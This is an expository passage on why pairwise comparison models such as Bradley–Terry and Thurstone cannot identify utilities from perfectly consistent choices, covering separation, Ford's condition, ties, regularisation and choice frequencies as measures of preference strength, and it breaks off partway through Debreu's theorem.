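# Non-identifiability of utility functions under noisy pairwise comparison models and the role of regularisation

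## Pairwise choices, utility and noise

Pairwise comparison models convert choices of the form "A rather than B" into a number for each option, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options. Psychologists have used such models to measure judgements of weight and handwriting, chess ratings come from a closely related model, and developers of large language models use them to learn what people want from a response. All of these uses depend on some inconsistency in the answers, because the models infer the distance between two options from how often the worse one wins. Perfectly consistent answers determine only a ranking, and infinitely many sets of utilities fit it, which statisticians call non-identifiability. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large utilities that makes the fitting procedure return a single set of utilities. Researchers disagree about how much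 that result reflects the person's preferences rather than the penalty.

### Three options and a table of wins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. Suppose a researcher asks this person to choose between each pair 100 times, on different days, and counts the answers. In the invented counts below, each row shows how many times the person chose one destination over each of the others.

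| | over Amsterdam | over Bangkok | over Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | – | 27 | 5 |
| Bangkok | 73 | – | 12 |
| Cardiff | 95 | 88 | – |

Ordinal utility represents only the ranking of options. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, then 1, 2 and 1,000 represent it equally well, because the order is the same. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. The Encyclopedia entry compares two pairs of options, one with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4, the other with 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but gives the second pair the higher average, 5 against 3.

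Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the relative size of differences. As with temperature, only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so if u is a cardinal utility for someone's preferences, a·u + b is too for any positive a. The relative sizes of the gaps are the *spacing* of the utilities. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff is twice the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok, as it is with utilities of 10, 20 and 40. Someone who finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff, and Amsterdam much worse, has the same ranking but a different spacing. The *scale* is the overall size of the gaps, measured in units of the noise in the person's choices. Doubling every gap relative to the noise changes the scale but not the spacing.

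### From a utility gap to a probability

People who compare the same two things on different occasions do not always give the same answer. From this the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), concluded that the impression an object makes on an observer fluctuates around a most common value. The models that followed share one form:

P(i chosen over j) = F(u_i − u_j)

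Here F is the noise model, a rising curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability. It passes through 50% at a gap of zero and approaches 100% as the gap grows. In the Bradley–Terry model F is the logistic function:

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

In the Thurstone model, each option's perceived utility varies normally around its mean, and the person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the variation has the same standard deviation s for every option and is independent between them, the difference between two perceived utilities has a standard deviation of √2·s, and so

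P(i chosen over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / (√2·s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the simplest of five cases that Thurstone worked out, Case V. The table compares the two curves after stretching the normal one to the same standard deviation as the logistic.

| Utility gap | Logistic | Normal, same spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% |
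| 5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The logistic column lets us convert the holidaymaker's choices into utilities. The holidaymaker chose Bangkok over Amsterdam 73 times in 100, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1. They chose Cardiff over Bangkok 88 times in 100, a gap of 2, and Cardiff over Amsterdam 95 times in 100, a gap of 3. If we set Amsterdam's utility to 0, Bangkok's is 1 and Cardiff's is 3.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit every set of counts. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the model follows from a rule that odds multiply along a chain. Bangkok's odds of beating Amsterdam are 73 to 27, or 2.7, and Cardiff's odds of beating Bangkok are 88 to 12, or 7.3. Their product is about 20 to 1, which matches the 95% in the table. If Cardiff had beaten Amsterdam only 60 times, no utilities would have fitted all three counts. Neither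 this model nor the Thurstone model can fit circular preferences, in which each option usually beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Hamilton and colleagues report that the logistic and normal versions usually give very similar fits. The curves diverge when the gap is large. At a gap of 5, the worse option wins about once in 150 choices on the logistic curve and once in 340 on the normal one, so the two curves can give rather different estimates of the gap when the choices are nearly one-sided.

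Both formulas also assume equal noise for every option. Thurstone showed why this matters in a companion article, *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), using three imaginary handwriting specimens. The standard deviation of judges' views is 1.5 times as large for specimen B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B is above A by A's standard deviation, and C is above B by B's standard deviation. Judges would then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the second gap is 1.5 times as large as the first. Equal frequencies imply equal gaps only when the options are equally hard to judge. Thurstone thought this was a safe assumption for metal weights that look alike, but a doubtful one for English compositions.

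Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of objects that makes impressions of them vary normally, rather than assuming that impressions vary normally along a scale that already exists in the mind. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct". The definition is still testable, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one object normal should do the same for its neighbours. When the data come from many people who each see a pair once, as most modern data do, the theory also has to assume that perceptions vary normally across the group.

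Pairwise choices cannot identify the size of the noise separately from the size of the utilities. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proved this for Thurstone's Case V. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 with a noise level of 1 predict the same choices as utilities of 0, 10 and 30 with a noise level of 10. Modellers therefore fix the noise level and measure utilities in units of it. Widely spread utilities then mean that the person chooses consistently, which could be due to strong preferences or to little noise.

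### Fitting utilities to answers

Real counts rarely match a model exactly, so statisticians look for the utilities that fit best. The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability of the observed answers if those utilities were the true ones. Write c_ij for the number of times that option i beat option j. If the answers are independent, the likelihood is a product over all of them:

L(u) = ∏ F(u_i − u_j)^c_ij

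In the holiday example, utilities of 0, 1 and 3 make the observed answers about 13,000 times as probable as utilities of 0, 1 and 2 would. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of utilities with the highest likelihood of all. In practice one maximises the logarithm, which has its peak in the same place:

û = the u that maximises Σ c_ij log F(u_i − u_j)

For the holiday counts the logistic version gives 0, 0.99 and 2.97.

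Identifiability is a matter of whether there is only one right answer to find. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, define a model as identifiable if two sets of utilities that produce the same choice probabilities must be the same set:

if P_u = P_u′, then u = u′

As written, the Bradley–Terry model fails this test because its formula uses only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing. This failure is harmless, since setting Amsterdam's utility to zero or making the utilities sum to zero removes it, provided that comparisons connect all the options at least indirectly. But an identifiable model can still lack a finite best estimate for a particular set of answers. If Cardiff had won every time, the likelihood would have kept rising as Cardiff's utility grew.

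A penalty changes what the procedure maximises. The commonest kind, the ridge penalty, subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities:

û = the u that maximises Σ c_ij log F(u_i − u_j) − λ Σ u_i²

The analyst chooses a positive number λ, which sets how heavily to penalise large utilities. With this penalty, the fit has exactly one finite solution, whatever the answers were.

### Where the models came from

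Thurstone's two articles of 1927 came out of the measurement of sensations and school work. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the logistic version from chess, in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929). According to Glickman (2013), in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, Zermelo was mainly concerned with tournaments in which players do not all meet equally often, and the solution was to give each player an unknown strength and estimate it by maximum likelihood. The work had little immediate following, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model, which now bears their names, in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from the Choice Axiom, which states that the relative chances of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Luce's theory does not involve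 fluctuating impressions, but it is closely related to Thurstone's. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley showed that Luce's axiom follows if the variation in each impression follows another bell-like curve, the double exponential, instead of the normal. Yellott later proved that no other curve has this effect once people choose among three options as well as between two. Machine learning researchers adopted the Bradley–Terry model much later. Fang and colleagues describe two uses of it with language models. One is to rank the models from people's votes between their responses. The other is to train a reward model, a network that learns from pairwise preferences to score a language model's responses, with the score serving as utility.

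### Two meanings of "deterministic"

Discussions of utility use "deterministic" in two ways. A *comparison* is deterministic if the same option would win every time the question was asked. An *option* is deterministic if its result is certain. A booked week in Cardiff is a sure outcome, whereas a raffle ticket that wins either Cardiff or Amsterdam is a lottery. Either kind of determinism can occur without the other, since the holidaymaker above chooses noisily between sure outcomes, and someone else might always choose the same one of two raffle tickets.

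Deterministic comparisons cause the kind of non-identifiability that calls for a penalty. On both the logistic and the normal curve, no finite utility gap gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so finite utilities cannot represent a choice that never varies. Yellott excluded such choices by convention before proving his results, but they are common in practice. Most people, for example, would take £20 over £10 every time they were asked.

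Whether the options are sure outcomes also affects which further questions could help. A consistent ranking of sure outcomes gives ordinal utility, while choices involving lotteries can show the distances between utilities. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking questions such as what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make a lottery exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, and the person values a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in utility. This method works even if the person's choices contain no noise. In the table of wins, Bangkok lies only a third of the way up. The two methods don't have to agree mathematically, and a person could well give both sets of answers.

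### Four views of what choices reveal

The main assumption of choice modelling, according to Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, is that how often a person chooses one option over another measures how much more they value it. Ordinalists hold that choices between sure outcomes identify only a ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow, quoted in *Expected utility* (2002), called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Many statisticians consider a penalty, or a prior distribution over plausible utilities, a proper way to complete an estimate that the choices don't fully determine. Others accept that preferences have strengths but look for them in different data, such as choices between lotteries.

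## Why perfectly consistent choices leave no single best utility

All four views accept the same mathematics. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so researchers can set both by convention without losing anything. Deterministic comparisons also don't determine the spacing between utilities, but setting that by convention would amount to a claim about what the person values.

### The zero point and the unit

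The two usual ways to fix the zero point are to set one option's utility to zero or to make all the utilities sum to zero. Both produce the same gaps between utilities but different margins of error. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, prove that the sum-to-zero convention minimises the total variance of the estimates. If the option set to zero is badly chosen, the uncertainty about it spreads to the estimates for all the others.

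Either convention is enough only if the comparisons link all the options. Suppose someone compares European cities with each other and Asian cities with each other, but never a European city with an Asian one. Then raising the utility of every Asian city by 10 leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that the best fit, if it exists, is unique exactly when the comparisons connect all the options. Their proof covers any noise model F whose logarithm curves downwards throughout, including the logistic and the normal.

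Only the ratio of utility to noise affects the choices, so analysts fix the unit of utility by fixing the noise level. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), for example, sets the noise of the Thurstone model to 1 before estimation.

Once the analyst has fixed the zero point and the unit, noisy choices determine everything else. Running the noise curve backwards converts each choice probability into a gap:

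u_i − u_j = F⁻¹(P(i chosen over j))

For the holidaymaker, the utility gap between Cardiff and Bangkok is therefore twice the gap between Bangkok and Amsterdam, whatever the unit. If the holidaymaker had always chosen Cardiff over Bangkok and Bangkok over Amsterdam, both gaps would be infinite and their ratio would be undefined.

### Why the fit never stops improving

Suppose a researcher asks someone to compare each pair of three options once, and the person chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. We can take any utilities that match this ranking, such as 2, 1 and 0, and multiply them all by a number t. The argument that no best fit exists then has four steps.

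1. In each answer the winner has the higher utility, so the gap g between winner and loser is positive.
2. Multiplying by t widens the gap to t·g. The predicted probability of the answer, F(t·g), rises towards 1 as t grows.
3. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, so it also rises towards 1.
4. On the logistic and normal curves no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 1. The likelihood of any finite utilities is therefore below 1.

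Doubling any set of utilities that ranks the options in the order the choices imply gives a better fit, so the likelihood has an upper limit that no set of utilities reaches. This holds whatever the spacing between the utilities, whether they are 2, 1 and 0 or 1,000, 1 and 0.

The numbers are easy to work out for the Bradley–Terry model. Call the gap between A and B *a*, and the gap between B and C *b*. The loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so lower is better and zero would be a perfect fit:

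loss = log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−b) + log(1 + e^−(a+b))

| Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Probability of all three answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 2.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 98.7% | 0.0135 |
| 9 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| 90 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

Which of the second and third rows fits better depends on the scale of the gaps, so comparing them does not show that B probably lies about midway between A and C. Gaps of 90 and 10 have the same spacing as gaps of 9 and 1, but they fit far better than gaps of 5 and 5. Gaps of 50 and 50 fit better still, and gaps of 450 and 50 fit better than those. Any spacing can fit better than any other if its scale is large enough, because at large scales the loss depends almost entirely on the smallest gap. Gaps of 10 and 90 have exactly the same loss as gaps of 90 and 10, so the three answers cannot show whether B is nearly as good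 as A or nearly as bad as C.

Fitting procedures behave accordingly. Zermelo's algorithm of 1929, as Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, set it out, works with strengths, where an option's strength is e raised to the power of its utility. In each round it replaces every strength as follows:

new strength of i = (wins of i) / Σ_j (comparisons of i with j) / (strength of i + strength of j)

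If A, B and C all start with a strength of 1, the first round changes their strengths to 2, 1 and 0. C's strength drops to zero because it has no wins, so its utility is minus infinity. The second round gives strengths of 2.4, 0.75 and 0. The utility gap between A and B grows from 0.69 after the first round to 1.16 after the second, and keeps growing without limit in later rounds.

Many programs nevertheless return finite utilities, because they stop once further improvement is small. The stopping rule therefore sets the scale of the results. A program that starts from equal utilities and uses gradient ascent on the likelihood will report gaps of about 14.5 for A, B and C if it stops when the loss falls to one in a million, and about 19 if it stops at one in a hundred million. Butler and Whelan (2000) say in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that when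 a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some of the estimates do not exist.

### Other assumptions about the noise

The proof assumed that the noise has a fixed size and that arbitrarily large errors are possible, though rare. Other assumptions lead to a different kind of failure.

Suppose the perceived utility of each option varies by at most half a unit in either direction. An option that is at least one unit better than another then wins every time, so F reaches 1 at a gap of 1. If someone always chooses A over B and B over C, gaps of 1 and 1 give a likelihood of exactly 1, as do gaps of 9 and 1 or 90 and 10. Best-fitting utilities now exist, but there are infinitely many of them, and they include every possible relative spacing of the options. Gaps of at least one unit still fit the choices better than smaller ones. Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026),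 in *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that when the noise is bounded, one-sided data can have finite best fits, although the set of them may be unbounded.

An analyst might also estimate the noise level from the data and allow it to be zero. Without noise, the person always picks the option with the higher utility, so any utilities in the right order predict all three answers with certainty. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit the answers as well as utilities of 1,000, 1 and 0. The answers therefore determine only the order of the utilities, as in ordinal utility theory.

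| Assumption about the noise | Highest likelihood | Utilities that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, errors of any size possible | 1, approached but never reached | None |
| Fixed size, errors bounded | 1 | All in the right order with large enough gaps |
| Size free, may be zero | 1 | All in the right order |

The first and last rows of the table describe the same situation in different units. Multiplying the utilities by t with the noise fixed at 1 has the same effect as dividing the noise by t with the utilities fixed. Infinite utilities with noise of 1 therefore predict the same choices as finite utilities with no noise.

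The Bradley–Terry model with a fixed zero point counts as identifiable only because the definition compares finite utilities, which never produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. Any set of utilities in the right order produces probabilities that approach 0 and 1 as its scale grows, so knowing those limiting probabilities perfectly would still not reveal the spacing between the utilities.

### Ford's condition

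In most data some pairs are one-sided and others are mixed. The mathematician Lester Ford found the exact dividing line for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957. A finite and unique maximum likelihood estimate exists if and only if the answers meet this condition:

*For every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group beats the other at least once.*

One win by any member of one group over any member of the other is enough. The condition is easier to check on a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Wu and colleagues explain that the condition holds if a path along the arrows leads from every option to every other. Graph theorists call such a diagram strongly connected.

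To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a group of items has beaten outsiders but never lost to one. Adding 1 to the utility of every item in the group leaves the differences within the group unchanged but raises its members relative to all outsiders. This makes every observed answer between the two groups more probable and none less probable. The step can be repeated indefinitely, so there is no best fit. This pattern is called *separation*. The condition can also fail because two groups have never been compared, in which case best fits may exist but each group has its own arbitrary zero point.

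Ford's condition is sufficient for a best fit to exist. If the utilities are very widely spread, there must be a wide gap somewhere in the ranking, and the condition guarantees that some option below the gap once beat an option above it. The model gives that answer a probability close to zero, so the likelihood of the whole dataset is also close to zero. The best fit must therefore lie within a bounded region, and the likelihood, being continuous, has a maximum on any bounded region that includes its edges.

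Separation can make some gaps infinite while others stay finite. Suppose another traveller compares four cities, ten times per pair, with these results:

| | over Cardiff | over Dublin | over Bangkok | over Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | – | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Dublin | 4 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Bangkok | 0 | 0 | – | 7 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0 | 3 | – |

Cardiff and Dublin each sometimes beat the other, as do Bangkok and Amsterdam, but neither Cardiff nor Dublin ever loses to Bangkok or Amsterdam, so the arrows between the two pairs all lead down from the first to the second. The fit puts Cardiff 0.41 above Dublin and Bangkok 0.85 above Amsterdam, which match the 6–4 and 7–3 results exactly. No distance from Dublin down to Bangkok is best, because the loss keeps falling as the distance grows. With the other two gaps fixed at those values, the loss is 13.00 at a distance of 5 and 12.840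 at a distance of 10, and it approaches 12.839 as the distance increases further. The remaining loss comes from the two mixed pairs, whose results no utilities could predict with certainty.

Butler and Whelan turn this into a general procedure. If the arrows lead from i to j and back, perhaps through other options, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead from i to j but not back, it is 1. If they lead in neither direction, it is arbitrary. Suppose the traveller also compares Oslo only with Cardiff and chooses Cardiff each time. Oslo and Bangkok are then both infinitely far below Cardiff. The difference between two infinite distances can be anything, so the data are compatible with any probability that Oslo would beat Bangkok.

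A single surprising answer can make every gap finite. If Amsterdam had beaten Cardiff once in their ten comparisons, the arrows would have led back up, and the best fit would have put Cardiff 0.18 above Dublin, Dublin 3.33 above Bangkok and Bangkok 0.56 above Amsterdam. That one answer out of 60 would have made the middle gap finite instead of infinite, and would also have narrowed the other two gaps because it counts against Cardiff and in favour of Amsterdam. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for a large class of noise models, an extra win can never lower the winner's estimated utility relative to any other option.

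### Other noise models and ties

Ford's proof used the Bradley–Terry formula, but the result depends little on the exact shape of the noise curve. Noothigattu and colleagues show that the same test for a finite best fit applies whenever F is continuous and strictly increasing, as long as one applies it separately to each set of options that the comparisons link. Switching to the Thurstone model therefore does not produce a finite best fit when choices are perfectly consistent.

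Sablica and colleagues generalise further, to models in which people rank several options or give graded answers. They find that when the data pass the test, continuity alone guarantees a finite best fit, even for noise with heavy tails, where large errors are fairly common. The converse, that data which fail the test have no finite best fit, also requires the choice probability to keep rising as the gap widens. Bounded noise violates this requirement.

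For pairwise choices, their criterion requires every win to lie on a closed loop of wins. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the three answers form a loop, and the best fit is finite and gives all three options equal utility. A perfectly consistent ranking contains no loops, so none of its answers meets the criterion.

Some surveys let people answer that two options are equal. In the usual models a person gives this answer when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold, which the analyst estimates together with the utilities. Gyarmati, Mihálykó and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluability of paired comparison data in stochastic paired comparison models*, worked out when such data have a finite and unique best fit. There are three requirements:

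1. At least one answer is a tie.
2. For every split of the options into two groups, either some member of one group ties with a member of the other, or each group beats the other at least once.
3. Some loop of answers contains more wins than ties. Along the loop each win runs from winner to loser, while a tie can run either way.

Earlier conditions were sufficient but stricter than necessary. In simulations with eight options and only 8 or 16 comparisons, many usable data sets failed to meet them.

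The last requirement is again that some answers conflict. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but calls A and C equal. Without noise, the two preferences would mean that A exceeds B and B exceeds C by more than the threshold, so A would exceed C by more than twice the threshold. The tie contradicts this, so at least one of the three answers must be affected by noise. The loop from A to B to C and back to A has two wins and one tie, and these three answers are enough to give a unique best fit. With logistic noise, the best fit has gaps of 0.73 between A and B and between B and C, and a threshold of 0.92.

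A finite estimate does not guarantee that the model describes the person. If this person gave the same three answers a hundred times, the best fit would not change. It would still give A only a 45% chance of beating B, even though A had won every time.

### The same problem in logistic regression

Pairwise comparison is a special case of logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. As Fang and colleagues describe, each comparison of option i with option j becomes an observation with the value 1 for i, −1 for j and 0 for all other options, and the weights are the utilities.

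In 1984 Adelin Albert and John Anderson distinguished three patterns in data that determine whether logistic regression has finite estimates. In *complete separation*, some set of weights predicts every outcome correctly, as with the ranking of A, B and C. In *quasi-complete separation*, the best weights get no outcome wrong but leave some observations exactly on the boundary between yes and no. In the table of four cities, for example, giving Cardiff and Dublin one utility and Bangkok and Amsterdam a lower one correctly predicts every answer between the two pairs but makes no prediction within either pair. In *overlap*, any set of unequal weights gets at least one outcome wrong. Finite estimates exist if and only if the data overlap, as Candès and Sur (2018) summarise the theorem in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*. The same holds for probit regression,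 which uses the normal curve.

The problem occurs in ordinary data. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) gives an example from a survey about visits to Lake Somerville in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual user fee had also visited the lake that year, so the effect of paying the fee has no finite estimate. An analyst who doesn't notice may mistake the large but finite number the software reports for a valid estimate. Checking for separation before fitting is straightforward, and Sablica and colleagues give a single linear program that detects it in all the models they cover.

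### Real and apparent determinism

One answer per pair makes even a noisy person look deterministic, since whichever option won has won 100% of the time. The holidaymaker with utilities of 0, 1 and 3 chooses noisily between every pair. If a researcher asks about each pair only once, though, the three answers will form a consistent ranking 94% of the time, and there will be no finite estimate. The chance of a finite estimate rises quickly as the researcher repeats the questions:

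| Times the researcher asks each pair | Chance of a finite estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 30 | 99.5% |

A simple bound shows that this works for any number of options. Let q be the largest choice probability between any two of n options, and let the researcher ask about each pair L times. The chance that a given option loses all L comparisons with a given rival is at most q^L. There are n(n − 1) such combinations of option and rival, and if none of them occurs, every pair has a win in both directions and Ford's condition holds. So

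chance of a finite estimate ≥ 1 − n(n − 1)·q^L

If q is below 1, the right-hand side approaches 1 as L grows, though perhaps slowly. With q at 99.9%, the researcher would need thousands of repetitions to get close to 1. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, note that most earlier theory assumed that winning probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They derive conditions without this assumption. One motivation is online gaming, where the best players almost never lose to the worst.

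When choices really are deterministic, repeating the questions does not produce a single best utility. Suppose someone always prefers £30 to £20 and £20 to £10. After a hundred questions about each of the three pairs, all 300 answers agree, and scaling up the utilities still always raises the likelihood. The extra answers do rule out small gaps in utility. If the chance of choosing £20 over £10 were below 97%, a hundred such choices in a row would occur less than 5% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that the gap is at least 3.5 on the logistic scale. A thousand unanimous answers raise this lower limit to 5.8, but no number of them gives an upper limit. The same lower limit applies to the gap between £20 and £30, so the answers don't show which gap is larger.

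No finite number of answers can prove that a choice is deterministic. A utility gap of 15 implies about one reversal in 3.3 million choices, which no experiment on a single person could distinguish from zero. In practice, we have to judge whether a choice is deterministic from what we know about the options. For example, we would expect someone to choose £20 over £10 every time, but their preference between Cardiff and Bangkok might vary from day to day.

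Adding intermediate options is another remedy for apparent determinism. Ford's condition requires a chain of wins in each direction, so a grandmaster and a beginner can have a finite estimated gap even if the beginner never beats the grandmaster, as long as players of intermediate strength link them through such chains. This is why the condition usually holds in large data sets with well-connected comparisons, as Fang and colleagues report. This remedy also fails for sums of money. Someone who always takes £20 over £10 will also take £15 over £10 and £20 over £15, so each new sum only adds more deterministic comparisons.

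Choices can also appear deterministic because of the features used to describe the options. Many models compute utility from an option's price, length or other measurements, and with enough measurements some weighted sum will fit the answers perfectly by chance. Candès and Sur calculated when this happens in logistic regression with many random, normally distributed measurements. If the outcomes are unrelated to the measurements, finite estimates no longer exist once there are more than half as many weights as observations. This limit is lower when the outcomes are more predictable. In simulations with 4,000 observations in which one outcome had a 90% chance, finite estimates always existed when the ratio of weights to observations was below 0.24, and never when it was above 0.28. More data will remove this kind of separation, provided the number of weights doesn't grow in proportion.

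Pooling answers from many people can also hide the fact that each person chooses consistently. If 80 people out of 100 always choose tea over coffee and the other 20 always choose coffee, tea is chosen 80% of the time in the pooled data, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a utility gap of 1.39. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a study of this type, in which Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant and fitted one set of utilities to everyone's answers. They point out that the noise model describes a single person whose perception of utility is imprecise. In pooled data, the gaps can be finite simply because people disagree, and their size then reflects how many people are on each side.

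## The view that choice frequencies measure strength of preference

A person who picks curry over pasta 73% of the time and curry over soup 88% of the time seems to prefer curry more strongly over soup than over pasta. Some psychologists and economists treat choice frequencies as measurements of how much more someone values one option than another. They reason that people often misjudge small differences in value but rarely large ones, so how often someone picks the option they value less shows how close the two are in value.

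The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation in the nineteenth century. Researchers in that field have since built scales from how often people notice a difference between two stimuli. One of their adages holds that equally often noticed differences are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Thurstone extended the approach to qualities with no physical scale, such as good handwriting. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, carried it over to preference by requiring a utility function to satisfy this rule:

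P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) if and only if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

In *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) use the term "psychometric utility" for a function whose differences represent the intensity of preferences. The absolute size of a difference represents how easy the comparison is. They argue that noisy choices can reveal such a function.

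### The inversion and its built-in test

Inverting the noise curve converts each choice frequency P into a utility gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gap is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). If the diner also picks pasta over soup 73% of the time, the utility gap between pasta and soup is about 1.

| Choice | Frequency | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry over pasta | 73% | 2.70 | 0.995 |
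| Pasta over soup | 73% | 2.70 | 0.995 |
| Curry over soup | 88% | 7.33 | 1.99 |

If soup has a utility of 0, pasta has about 1 and curry about 2, so pasta lies halfway between them. The first two rows fix both gaps, so the third can be used to test the model. Odds multiply along a chain in this model, so the log-odds of curry over soup must equal the sum of the other two, and they do (0.995 + 0.995 = 1.99). The number of such tests grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options have nine independent gaps but 45 pairs, which leaves 36 frequencies to check the model. This is the best argument for the view, because there would be no reason to expect the log-odds to add up if frequencies had nothing to do with distances on a common scale.

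The test needs a lot of data, however. With 100 answers per pair, curry could beat soup from 78% to 95% of the time without a statistically significant discrepancy at the 5% level. The Thurstone model predicts 89% where the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88%, so passing the test is little evidence for one curve over the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that standard practice in machine learning is simply to assume that the model holds.

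Some choices clearly do not fit this view. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts a counterexample that the statistician Leonard Savage put to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. Yet he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he chooses the favoured option 52% of the time in each of the first two comparisons, both noise curves predict that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time. The two bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike, while a pony is hard to compare with either. Frequencies therefore depend on similarity as well as on strength of preference. Luce and his co-author Patrick Suppes admitted that they could not fully answer the objection. Inverting a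 noise curve to measure strength of preference is safest when all pairs of options are about equally hard to compare.

Davidson and Marschak tested a weaker requirement, that someone who usually chooses a over b and b over c will choose a over c at least as often as a over b or b over c. Their subjects were 17 Stanford students, who chose between bets with small stakes. In a pilot study, people almost always repeated their earlier choices, perhaps from memory, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. The main experiment therefore never offered the same pair twice. Davidson and Marschak instead counted cycles, in which a student chose bet a over b, b over c and c over a. Random choice would produce cycles in 25% of triples. If the requirement held, and all the probabilities it allows were equally likely, 13.75% of triples would be cycles. The students averaged 10.4 cycles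 in 76 triples, or 13.7%. This agreement is weak support for inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies, because a student with a fixed ranking and no noise would have produced no cycles.

### Where the curve comes from

The inversion needs a curve, and Luce's choice axiom supplies one. Under the axiom, the relative chances of two options are the same on every menu, so the probability P_S(i) of choosing i from a small menu S follows from the probabilities P_T on a fuller menu T:

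P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ_{k in S} P_T(k)

Suppose the diner, offered all three dishes, picks curry 66.5% of the time, pasta 24.5% and soup 9%. Without soup on the menu, curry's share should be 66.5 / (66.5 + 24.5), or 73%, as in the table. Hamilton and colleagues set out the proof that the axiom holds exactly when every option has a positive strength and people choose in proportion to these strengths. The choice probabilities determine the strengths up to a constant factor, which corresponds to the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley–Terry utilities.

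The economist Daniel McFadden applied Luce's formula to everyday decisions such as how to travel to work. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* derives the formula by treating utility as a weighted sum of an option's measured features plus a double exponential error for everything the analyst cannot observe. The analyst can then estimate the weights from many people who each choose once, provided that they all share the same weights. Suppose the fitted weights are −0.5 for each pound of fare and −0.05 for each minute of travel. Their ratio implies that travellers would pay 10p to save a minute. Doubling the noise would halve both weights and leave the ratio unchanged, so economists can put a price on time without knowing how noisy the choices are.

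### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that frequencies can determine the spacing of utilities even if nobody knows the curve. As Davidson and Marschak report the theorem, it requires the following:

1. The person always chooses one of the two options, so P(a over b) + P(b over a) = 1, and no probability is exactly 0 or 1.
2. If P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d), then P(a over c) ≥ P(b over d). This is the *quadruple condition*.
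3. If b beats a with a probability of at most q, and c beats a with a probability of at least q, then some option d beats a with a probability of exactly q.
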